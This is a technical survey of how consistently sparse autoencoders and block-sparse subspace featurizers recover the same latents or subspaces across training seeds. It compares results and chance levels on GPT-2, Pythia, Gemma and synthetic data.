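A cutoff from the null model shows only whether a match is better than chance. Two three-dimensional blocks with an overlap of 0.05 would easily pass it while sharing almost nothing, so a claim that two runs found the same subspace also needs an overlap threshold close to 1, fixed in advance. Plotting the share of matches at every threshold shows how much the conclusion depends on that choice. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this, the share of stable latents fell as the threshold rose, but the ranking of SAE designs stayed the same.

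In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) show that applying a threshold can hide how similar the average scores of different runs are. They trained dictionaries with three seeds on synthetic data made from 384 known features. Each feature's score was its highest absolute cosine similarity with any learned direction. They counted a feature as recovered if its score was at least 0.927, a threshold they calculated from how close the true features are to each other. The average score differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds, but 55% of the features were recovered with some seeds and not with others.

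The number of features recovered also understates how much the set of recovered features changes between seeds. For the first two seeds, 151 features were recovered with only one of the two, 91 with one seed and 60 with the other, so the totals differed by only 31. For the other two pairs of seeds, 134 and 141 features were recovered with only one seed of the pair, while the totals differed by 12 and 43.

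Much of this instability comes from where the threshold lies. The average score was about 0.90, just below the threshold of 0.927, so a small change in direction could move many features across it. At a threshold of 0.8, each run recovered 97 to 98% of the features. Tajfar and Tajfar did not test language models, so the 55% figure is not an estimate for those models, but the same turnover can occur wherever many scores lie near the threshold. Recording which features each run recovers, along with their scores, shows this turnover.

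## What repeated runs of standard sparse autoencoders show

When researchers train the same SAE twice from different starting weights, the share of latents that recur can be as low as 30% or above 80%, depending on the training objective, dictionary size and matching rule. A latent that doesn't recur could be noise, or it could be one of many ways to describe structure that both runs found. The published subspace comparisons give the second explanation some support, but less than they appear to, because the subspaces are so large that unrelated ones would also overlap.

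### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They counted a latent as recurring in a second run only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights paired it with the same latent there. Under this strict rule, 42% of the latents recurred. The figure was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B.

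Additional runs contain matches for some of the remaining unmatched latents. In a comparison of nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight. The unmatched share fell more slowly with each added run, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero.

Agreement fell when the SAE had more latents or could use more of them at once, and it rose with longer training. Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the latent fires. Its assigned partner in the other run fired on fragments of longer words, often in other languages, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents that appear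 in another.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more optimistic conclusion using a different score. They pair the $m$ latents of two runs one-to-one and average the absolute cosines of the pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lvert\langle d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\rangle\rvert ,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible pairings. The abbreviation stands for "pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient", although the score uses only decoder directions and no activations. TopK SAEs reached 0.82 on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and 0.79 on that of Gemma-2-2B. In the published version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they recommend reporting such a score alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

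Song and colleagues' average cosine of 0.82 is compatible with a match rate of 42% because they used half as many latents, ignored the encoder, and chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. For TopK on Pythia-160M, the chosen setting was 20 active latents, the smallest number they tried. Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller dictionaries and fewer active latents raise agreement.

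The similarity of matched latents across runs also depends strongly on how often they fire. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.51 for matched latents that fire at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for those that fire more than 26,700 times. Pairs with higher cosines also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions at an average of 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11.

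Their synthetic data suggest one reason why large dictionaries differ between runs. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, the true features had a mean cosine of 0.95 with their best-matching latents, but the mean cosine between two runs was only 0.77. The spare latents had no true features left to match, so they varied from run to run. Dictionaries that were too small also differed. With 80 latents for 800 features, the mean cosine was 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs.

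### Whether L1 or TopK gives more agreement

The studies disagree about whether SAEs with an L1 penalty are more reproducible than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that they are, and later work by Gerasimov and colleagues and by Delisle and Tan supports this. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with scores on Pythia-160M of 0.47 for ReLU SAEs with L1 and 0.82 for TopK SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) also reports a slightly lower average cosine for ReLU than for TopK (0.53 against 0.56) in one comparison on a vision model.

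Differences in how the studies treat rarely active latents could explain much of this. Song and colleagues averaged over the whole dictionary, and their ReLU SAEs had many latents that almost never fired. Such latents receive little training, so their directions are unlikely to match across runs. Delisle and Tan left out latents that fire on fewer than about one token in a thousand, and Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that pushes inactive latents back into use. An L1 penalty may therefore produce a more reproducible set of active latents but also more useless ones. Scoring one study's SAEs both with and without the rarely active latents would test this.

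### Two ways to raise agreement, and their costs

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* added a small penalty on the sum of squared weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among the latents still in use, the share that met the strict encoder-and-decoder rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, about 90% of the latents collapsed. In one case, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained in use, and an automated procedure failed to produce a valid explanation for 115 of the 300 it tried. The researchers suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

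Another approach is to replace the encoder. A normal encoder estimates the code in a single step, and its errors affect how the decoder learns. Choi and colleagues instead run a small optimization for each activation to find the best non-negative code under an L1 penalty. They then refit the active values without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage it causes. They also add a loss term that penalizes similar directions among latents that fire together.

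Choi and colleagues compared this method with six SAE designs on two vision models and two small language models. Its mean cosine between runs was 0.84, about 18% above the average of the six designs but only 2% above the best of them. The gain was larger for the codes, where the mean correlation between the activation values of matched latents was 0.78, 36% above the average and 13% above the best competitor. Training took 8 to 10 times as long as for a TopK SAE, and encoding new activations took about 20 times as long. They haven't tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

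Their experiments also show how duplicates can inflate a consistency score. On one vision model, a version without the term that discourages similar directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.85 between runs, compared with 0.78 for the full method. But about 5,600 of its 12,288 latents were near-copies of others, while the full method had about one near-copy. When they removed the duplicates, the simpler version's score fell.

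### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

To measure how often individual latents recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with up to 64 active at once, and was trained on activations from a billion tokens of web text. The runs used the same data order and differed only in their starting weights. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 for a match, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 runs on average.

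They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In the main setup, 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The remaining 38% must have a mean rate of about 0.6 for the overall average to be 0.75, so a second run would miss many of them.

The shares depend strongly on the training objective. In the table below, BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch rather than per token, HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, and JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent.

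| SAE | Mean active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU with L1 is the most stable, but it reconstructs less well at a similar number of active latents. When its reconstruction nearly equals TopK's (0.856 against 0.862), it is still more stable but needs almost three times as many active latents.

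Results varied widely across other models and layers. In a separate comparison of TopK SAEs, the unstable share in GPT-2 fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma-2-2B, it stayed below 5% for every layer and dictionary size tested. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 9.6% to 46.8% when the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 65,536 latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, so more training did not remove the problem. The stable share was still rising at the end, but at a slowing rate.

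They also repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Most latents were then unstable, and the stable share fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds. The recurrence in the trained network therefore can't come only from the text, the SAE design or the matching rule. Automatic descriptions of the random network's latents could still score well, as they can for SAEs whose parts are frozen at random values.

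Latents from many runs can be combined into a more stable dictionary. The researchers pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates, and trained the resulting dictionary for another 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. The main drawback is having to train the source SAEs, although a modest number was enough. During the extra training, some latents drifted towards directions with lower reappearance rates, which suggests that the less stable directions help reconstruction and are not purely accidents of initialization.

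### What the unstable latents respond to

Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tend to respond to spelling. Typical descriptions of unstable latents mention words that start with "Tro" or contain "cran", while those of stable latents mention phrases such as "so as to" or words about peace and calm. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 sorted a balanced set of 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

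Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much stable and unstable latents contribute to reconstruction and prediction. They set randomly chosen latents from each group to zero, measured the loss of explained variance, and fed the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 to measure how much worse it predicted the next token. Because unstable latents fire less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones, which amounts to about 1.6 times as many activations given the average frequencies. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage on both measures.

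The test shows that a typical unstable latent has little effect. Because the test averages over random samples, it could miss a few unstable latents with large effects, and Delisle and Tan later found some.

### Whether the unstable latents share a subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues offer four pieces of evidence that the unstable latents of different runs divide up the same region of activation space.

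The first concerns size. The effective rank of the unstable latents, 0.59 to 0.65 times GPT-2's 768 dimensions, is lower than the 0.80 or so for equally large samples of stable latents. Unstable latents therefore spread over fewer directions. (These values come from the singular values of the matrix of directions. Using their squares, as the earlier formula based on variances does, would give lower ones.)

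They also compared the spans of the unstable latents in different runs, using the one-sided explained-variance score described earlier. On average over all pairs of the 96 runs, the strongest directions of one run's unstable latents explained a second run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own strongest directions did. This was true for every number of directions they plotted.

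A logistic regression trained to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run had nearly the same F1 score when applied to another run. The F1 score combines precision with the share of unstable latents found. When there were enough runs to label the latents reliably, it reached 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the definition of "unstable". Labeling every latent unstable would score about 0.2 or less.

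Finally, they built a toy model with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrelated features in almost every run. The latents matched to the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, but the subspaces they spanned overlapped more between runs than random subspaces would.

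### How far this evidence goes

The region's large size weakens the comparison of spans, because a random subspace of about 450 dimensions would explain 59% of any set of directions on average. Gerasimov and colleagues don't give a chance level for their GPT-2 curves. The left-hand end of the curves is more informative, because 50 random directions would explain only 6.5%. Even there, agreement could arise because all latents tend to point along the same strong directions of the layer. Testing how well one run's stable latents explain another run's unstable ones would show whether the unstable latents have a region of their own.

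The classifier avoids chance overlap, but it doesn't test for a shared subspace. A subspace that contains a direction also contains the opposite direction, and a linear classifier can't put both on the same side of a boundary through the origin. For the classifier to work this well, the unstable latents must point mostly towards one side of the space. That tendency is reproducible, but the latents could have it without sharing a subspace.

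Suppose, however, that every run does place its roughly 1,600 unstable latents in the same 450 dimensions. If these latents were random directions in that region, a latent's best match in another run would have an average cosine of about 0.16, and practically none would reach 0.7. The spans would agree almost perfectly, yet the runs would have no features in common. A shared region could therefore mean either that the runs represent the same small subspaces with different axes or that they fill the region arbitrarily. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing much smaller subspaces, such as one for each multi-dimensional feature.

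The toy model doesn't settle the question either. Its plane takes up 2 of 32 dimensions, or 6%, while the region in GPT-2 takes up more than half. Geometry also makes it a questionable example of rotated axes. If four directions are evenly spaced in a plane, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.707. So if every run had placed four or more well-spread latents in the plane, any latent lying in it would have had a match. The low reappearance rate must mean that many latents pointed partly out of the plane or that they covered only part of it.

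Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results show one way instability can arise and don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way. Delisle and Tan identified another cause of instability.

### One direction rebuilt from different latents

Delisle and Tan showed that TopK SAEs have many equally good ways to reconstruct the dominant first principal component that massive activations produce. Let $v$ be the direction of the component and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. One run could learn two latents with the directions

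$$d_+ = 0.5\,v + 0.866\,u, \qquad d_- = 0.5\,v - 0.866\,u .$$

To reconstruct the activation $3v$, both latents take the value 3. Their components along $u$ cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. Another run could do the same with a different direction $u'$ perpendicular to $v$. If $u$ and $u'$ are also perpendicular to each other, every cosine between the two runs' latents is 0.25. TopK doesn't penalize either solution, even though a single latent along $v$ would be enough.

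The two pairs of latents differ by more than a rotation of the axes inside a shared subspace. They span planes that share only the line along $v$, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. The other dimension of each plane is arbitrary.

Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, usually with five seeds. In most experiments, changing the seed also changed the order of the training batches. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, or about 1% of its active latents. At most 2.6% of the tiles had a match in another run. Five of the ten dictionaries also contained one or two latents that pointed almost exactly along the component, and these recurred in every run.

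The tiles disproportionately affect importance rankings. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero. On average, 47 of GPT-2's 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, about as few of the top 50 had a match. In the two Gemma-2 models, where the first component carries less of the variance (70% and 78%), 87% to 92% of the top 50 recurred. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the first component carries only 11% of the variance, 96% recurred.

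The example shows why removing one tile does so much damage. Without $d_+$, the reconstruction of $3v$ becomes $1.5v - 2.6u$, so the model receives a strong signal along $u$ that was never in the activation. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top-50 latent that is perpendicular to the first component. In four models, this alone caused 88 to 100% of the average damage.

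When all 50 latents were removed from Qwen at once, however, losing their combined part along the first component raised the loss by 4.4 nats per token, compared with 2.0 for the perpendicular part. Together these latents carry a signal the model depends on, but their individual importance mostly reflects how one run happened to divide that signal among them.

### Restoring agreement about the important latents

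An L1 penalty breaks the tie between the two solutions by favoring the one with less total activation. In the example, the two latents have a total activation of 6, while a single latent along $v$ has 3. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Neither the number of active latents nor the reconstruction error outside the first component changed by more than 1%.

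Agreement across the whole dictionary improved much less, from 46% to 57%. Stronger penalties raise it further but eventually damage the reconstruction, as their results for two runs on Pythia-1.4B show:

| L1 weight | Top 50 that recur | All latents that recur | Active latents | Unexplained variance outside the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 62.5% | 64 | 22.8% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 67.5% | 63 | 22.7% |
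| 1 | 98% | 79.4% | 62 | 23.4% |
| 3 | 100% | 87.6% | 50 | 27.3% |
| 10 | 98% | 92.8% | 8 | 53.5% |

With the L1 penalty, the number of GPT-2 latents moderately aligned with the first component rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and the share of them that recurred rose from 3% to 72%. The penalty therefore did not simply replace the tiles with one aligned latent. The two-latent example explains why TopK runs can disagree, but it does not explain everything that an L1 penalty changes.

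A second remedy is to remove the first component from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction of everything outside the component also improved, by 34% in Qwen and by up to 5% in the other models. Again, the dictionary as a whole changed less, and in GPT-2 the share of all latents that recurred fell from 46.6% to 44.3%.

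For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine with the first component is 0.01 or more. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then recurred. These are different latents with smaller effects; in GPT-2, removing one raised the loss by an average of 0.013 nats, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50.

The top 50 also appear more or less reliable depending on how the researchers remove a latent. They tested a second method, which replaces each of the latent's non-zero values with another of its typical non-zero values instead of zero. Under the ranking this method produces, 83% of the top 50 in GPT-2 recurred without any repair, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

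These results are more consistent with those of Gerasimov and colleagues than they appear. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found that more important latents recur slightly more often, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. The trend reverses only at the very top of the importance ranking. A random sample of unstable latents would contain few tiles, but a researcher who studies the most important latents would be looking mostly at tiles.

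### Overlaps beside their chance levels

Delisle and Tan also compared subspaces and reported the chance level for each comparison. In each run, they took the latents whose squared cosine with the first component was more than five times the median. This group is much broader than the tiles, since about 13% of random directions would meet this threshold. They computed the projection overlap between the spans of these groups in different runs. The last column below gives the corrected overlap, which is 0 at chance.

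| Model | Dimensions of the span | Width of the layer | Overlap | Chance | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 318 | 512 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 455 | 768 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 4,096 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 713 | 2,048 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 3,584 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 4,096 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |

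The raw overlaps rank the models misleadingly because they include the overlap that random subspaces of the same size would produce. This chance overlap accounts for most of GPT-2's 0.683. After correction, Qwen shows more agreement than GPT-2, although its raw overlap is only 0.358. Pythia-70M has the highest raw overlap and one of the lowest corrected overlaps.

All the overlaps are above chance, and the first component alone cannot explain this. Sharing that direction exactly would add at most 1/141, or about 0.007, to the overlap between two 141-dimensional spans in Qwen. The runs must have more in common, although some of it could be a general tendency to represent the layer's other strong directions.

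The corrected values are also far from 1. In GPT-2, the group's 455 latents span 455 dimensions, as 455 unrelated directions would, so there is no sign of many latents redundantly covering a smaller subspace. Delisle and Tan report only the average over the principal angles, so Qwen's corrected overlap of 0.33 could reflect either a close match in a few dimensions or a loose match in all dimensions.

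## What repeated runs of subspace-learning methods show

Block featurizers return subspaces of a few dimensions, so chance overlap is much smaller than for the large spans of unstable SAE latents. On synthetic data with known features, most blocks recur when the seed changes. The main exception occurs when a feature is in a single block in one run but split between two in another.

### Ten runs on known features

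*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Jerpelea and Ananthram, uses a synthetic dataset with 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half are line segments, and the rest are curved shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral). Each shape lies in its own randomly oriented subspace of at most three dimensions, and each of the 300,000 samples is the sum of points from four features. The researchers trained the Grassmannian featurizer with 256 three-dimensional blocks, four of them active per sample. These settings should suit the method, since every feature fits in a block and there are twice as many blocks as features.

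To score a run, they paired each feature with the block whose firing correlated best with it and computed the $R^2$ between the block's contribution and the feature's true contribution. The average $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for single latents of an SAE with the same number of parameters. Grouping the SAE's latents after training, based on their firing statistics, raised its score to 0.65. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped latents' score fell to 0.59, while the blocks' score stayed at 0.77.

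Even a block with exactly the right span would score below 1. This encoder projects the whole activation onto the block, so the other three active features leak into the code. On average, a random vector has 3/128 of its squared length inside a given three-dimensional subspace. If all features are equally large, the leakage adds an error of about $3 \times 3/128 = 0.07$, which limits the score to roughly 0.93.

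Fel and colleagues' three block featurizers scored 0.93 to 0.97 on a very similar dataset, where the best possible score was about 0.99. They reported each featurizer's score at its best settings from a sweep, whereas Jerpelea and Ananthram used one fixed setting. This may explain part of the difference between their results. A separately trained encoder can remove some of the leakage.

### Which features recur

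Jerpelea and Ananthram then trained ten featurizers on the same data with different seeds. A single block almost always recovered the segments, spheres, helices and tori. Recovery of the other shapes, including circles, disks and Swiss rolls, varied from seed to seed. Dimension alone doesn't explain the difference, because spheres and Swiss rolls both span three dimensions.

Every feature was recovered in exactly one block in at least one of the ten runs. When one block wasn't enough to reach an $R^2$ of 0.8, the feature either reached it with two blocks or still fell short with eight.

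The researchers also computed the correlation between the firing of every block in one run and every block in another, but for only one of the 45 possible pairs of seeds. The table was close to an identity matrix, so most blocks had one clear counterpart and little correlation with the rest. The pattern was weaker for blocks whose features tended to divide. Firing correlations alone can't show that two blocks span the same subspace, but the recovery scores show that many of the blocks also reconstruct the same known features. Repeating the ten runs on data with co-occurring features gave similar recovery scores and divisions.

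### How a feature comes to occupy two blocks

When two blocks share a feature, they usually cover nearly orthogonal parts of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Around the third epoch, the two blocks in a pair began to specialize in the same feature, and their subspaces became more similar for a while. The subspaces then moved apart until they were almost orthogonal.

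The researchers measured similarity by $\lVert D_A D_B^{\top}\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles, without dividing by the number of dimensions. Identical three-dimensional blocks would therefore score 3. The similarity peaked at about 0.3, so the blocks were never close to being copies. The researchers describe this peak as twice the random baseline, but the expected value for two random three-dimensional subspaces in 128 dimensions is $3 \times 3/128 = 0.07$, which makes the peak about four times chance. They don't explain how they computed their baseline. Their baseline could be higher if they used pairs of trained blocks, which may favor the same directions.

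Their tentative explanation is that both blocks first learn the feature's strongest directions. Each block then learns only from the samples it fires on, which reinforces the differences between the two. Once each block covers variation that the other misses, removing either one would raise the loss.

The pairs fired together only occasionally, though more often than chance. This is puzzling because two blocks that cover perpendicular parts of a feature reconstruct it best when both fire. A simple calculation suggests why firing only one loses little accuracy. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere, one block covers the horizontal plane, the other covers the vertical axis, and only the block with the larger code fires. The plane block then reconstructs points near the equator and the axis block reconstructs points near the poles, and together they capture 80% of the feature's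 variance. Firing both blocks would recover the remaining 20%, but would use one more of the sample's four active blocks, which another feature needs.

Changing the settings didn't stop features from being divided. It happened with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 would allow exactly one block per feature. Allowing more active blocks caused more features to be divided, and with eight active blocks every feature was. Adding an auxiliary loss for unused blocks had little effect, as did gradually changing the number of active blocks.

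### Comparing unions of blocks

Suppose a feature spans the first three coordinate axes, $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. Run A has one block that spans exactly these axes. Run B splits the feature between block B1, which spans $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_4$, and block B2, which spans $e_3$, $e_5$ and $e_6$.

| Run A's block compared with | Cosines of the principal angles | Share of A's block inside | Share inside A's block |
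|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B1 and B2 together | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

If a match required an overlap of 0.9, comparing single blocks would count the feature as missing from run B, even though the union of B1 and B2 contains all of it. The last entry is only 0.50 because the union has three extra directions. If run B's contributions hardly vary along those directions, keeping only the main principal components of the two blocks' summed contributions removes the extra directions and raises the share to 1.

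Both runs may divide the feature, but in different ways. Suppose run A divides it into the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$ and the line along $e_3$, while run B divides it into the line along $(1,1,1)$ and the plane perpendicular to that line. The two planes overlap by 0.67 and the two lines by 0.33, but each run's plane and line together span the same three dimensions. The researcher therefore has to combine the blocks within each run before comparing the runs.

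Pooling blocks makes chance agreement more likely, because 43 random three-dimensional blocks are enough to span all 128 dimensions. Even two blocks, if they are the best pair from 256 random candidates, would cover about 12% of a given three-dimensional subspace, compared with 2% for one random block. It is therefore safer to choose blocks by their firing instead of their overlap, limit the pool size in advance, and run the same procedure on random blocks to find the chance level.

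A matching union also doesn't guarantee matching contributions. In the sphere example, the two blocks together span the whole feature but reproduce only 80% of its variance, because they never fire together. Comparing the sum of the two blocks' contributions on each input with the other run's contribution would reveal the difference.

### Making similar blocks compete

Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the number of divided features with a new selection rule, Tournament Top-K. For each sample, it works as follows:

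1. Go through the blocks in order of code norm, from largest to smallest.
2. If a block overlaps an already accepted block by more than 0.1, skip it and credit the accepted block with a win. Otherwise accept it.
3. Stop once the sample has its full number of active blocks.
4. If two blocks ever overlap by more than 0.5, the one with more wins permanently takes precedence over the other.

The thresholds apply to a different measure of overlap, which counts only the directions the blocks use. The rule starts after about 16 epochs, so the blocks have time to specialize.

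If two blocks share a feature, the rule often prevents them from firing together, so each has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature alone. Their subspaces become more alike until the overlap passes 0.5 and one block takes over. Blocks that are similar only early in training later learn different features and stop competing. The two cases look the same early on, so the decision becomes permanent only at the higher threshold.

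On the data with co-occurring features, the new rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. (The mean $R^2$ reported earlier is also 0.77, by coincidence.) These shares limit how well two runs can agree. If recovery in one run were independent of recovery in another, both runs would recover the same 59% ($0.77^2$) of the manifolds under the old rule and 81% under the new one. The actual overlap is probably higher, because some shapes are consistently easier to recover, but it can't exceed 77% under the old rule or 90% under the new one.

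The test used only synthetic features in randomly oriented subspaces. In a real network, two distinct features might share a direction, and the rule could then stop their blocks from firing on the same input.

### Several features in one block

The opposite problem also occurs, with one block representing as many as three line segments. This barely lowers the recovery score if researchers compute it only on samples that contain the feature, as Fel and colleagues do. Each sample contains four of the 128 features, so when one segment is present, each of the other two is present only 2.4% of the time. Together they lower the $R^2$ by about 0.05.

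High recovery scores for the segments therefore don't guarantee that the same blocks will recur. For example, run A might combine segments 1, 2 and 3, while run B combines segments 1, 4 and 5. If the segments are perpendicular, the two blocks have an overlap of 1/3, and their firing correlation is also about 1/3. The near-identity table suggests that such regrouping was uncommon, at least between the two seeds compared.

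Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to prevent merging by giving the featurizer a mix of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks. Selecting blocks by norm favored the wide blocks, and dividing the norm by the square root of the width favored the narrow ones. Two other selection methods also failed. The loss would have been lower with each feature in a block of the right width, but training didn't reach that arrangement. Once a feature had settled in a block during the first epochs, moving it to another would have raised the loss for a long time. A feature's block therefore depends heavily on early training, which may be one reason results differ between seeds.

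### Evidence from vision models

Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained block featurizers on two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP. Most features were spread over several blocks, so the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on the features they studied.

They then trained a block crosscoder, a featurizer with one shared code and a separate decoder for each model. In a synthetic test, it sometimes used one block for two unrelated features, one from each model. This can happen because a block has several coordinates and each decoder can use different ones, whereas a single latent has only one value for both decoders to share. Reserving some blocks for each model made these collisions much rarer.

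The researchers matched the crosscoder's blocks by firing rate to those of featurizers trained on each model separately. They found counterparts for 82% of the DINOv3 blocks and 53% of the CLIP blocks. The crosscoder has a different architecture and learns from both models, so these percentages don't measure how often blocks reappear between seeds. The lower figure for CLIP could mean that its blocks are less reproducible or that the crosscoder represents CLIP poorly.

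### Other subspace methods

Fel and colleagues show that a method can learn useful subspaces and still recover features badly if it combines the subspaces incorrectly. They tested a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which learns a set of subspaces but treats each activation as coming from one of them. On sums of several features, its recovery score was 0.38. When they kept the learned subspaces but let several contribute to one activation, the score rose to 0.88. Two runs of such a method could therefore find matching, useful subspaces even though each run reconstructs the features badly.

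Dalili and Mahdavi report average scores over several seeds for their block featurizer, SASA. On synthetic data, almost every feature of up to 12 dimensions was covered by a single group (their term for a block) of width 16. This count is based on decoder spans, and a group can span a feature without firing every time the feature is present. A wide group can also hold several small features. The result may therefore be less of an improvement over Jerpelea and Ananthram's than it appears.

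SASA's accuracy on GPT-2 in predicting which member of a family, such as which weekday, a text mentions varied by only 0.5 percentage points across three seeds. This consistency doesn't show that the same groups recur, because a different group could do equally well in each run. For some of the reported scores, the seeds or data splits vary only the evaluation, so a small spread doesn't measure variation from retraining. Accuracy also rose from 86.2% to 94.8% when the classifier could use up to four groups instead of one, which suggests that some families are spread over several groups.

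Dalili and Mahdavi also measured the overlap between groups within one GPT-2 dictionary. Among the 500 most active groups, the median of the largest cosine between two groups was 0.131, about what random five-dimensional subspaces would give. This rules out widespread duplication but not features split between groups, because two perpendicular halves of one feature would overlap just as little.

Neighbor distance minimization, which divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces, can also reach different solutions. In toy models, Huang and Hahn found that training often got stuck with one subspace mixing two sets of features. They picked pairs of subspaces with high losses and randomly rotated each pair, which helped, though less in larger models. In one toy model, the loss fell from 0.011 to 0.004 once the two sets were separated, so a researcher with several runs could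 discard those with a high loss without knowing the true features.

On GPT-2, settings that scored equally well could produce different numbers of subspaces. Average scores on tests of where the model stores known information ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across settings, and two settings tied at 0.71. One divided the four layers tested into 11, 11, 12 and 13 subspaces, and the other into 12, 15, 14 and 15. Matching these subspaces one-to-one would leave some without a partner. Pooling has to stay limited because all the subspaces of any run together span the whole layer. The learned rotation also starts from the identity matrix in every run, so repeated runs may agree partly because they share a starting point.

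### Testing blocks on a language model

A direct test would train the same block featurizer several times on one layer of a language model and compare individually matched blocks. SASA on GPT-2 small is a practical choice because each run fits on one GPU. With five seeds and the same text in the same order, only the starting weights would differ. The main steps would be:

1. Match blocks across runs by the correlation between their code norms on held-out text.
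2. Set each block's dimension from the variance of its contributions, using a rule fixed in advance.
3. Report all the principal angles for each matched pair, including pairs that match badly.
4. Repeat the comparison with small unions of blocks, and compare the summed contributions on the same inputs.
5. Run the whole procedure on random blocks and on featurizers trained on an untrained copy of GPT-2.

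The main SASA dictionary for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six dimensions each. For a given group, the best of 4,096 random candidates would have a projection overlap of less than 0.02, so an overlap of 0.9 could not result only from the groups' dimension and the search over many candidates.

If the principal angles between matched blocks were small, the runs would have found the same subspaces, even if they used different axes within them. If the angles were large between single blocks but small between unions of blocks, that would suggest split or merged features. If the unions also matched no better than chance, the blocks would be arbitrary results of each run, even if every run reconstructed the activations well.

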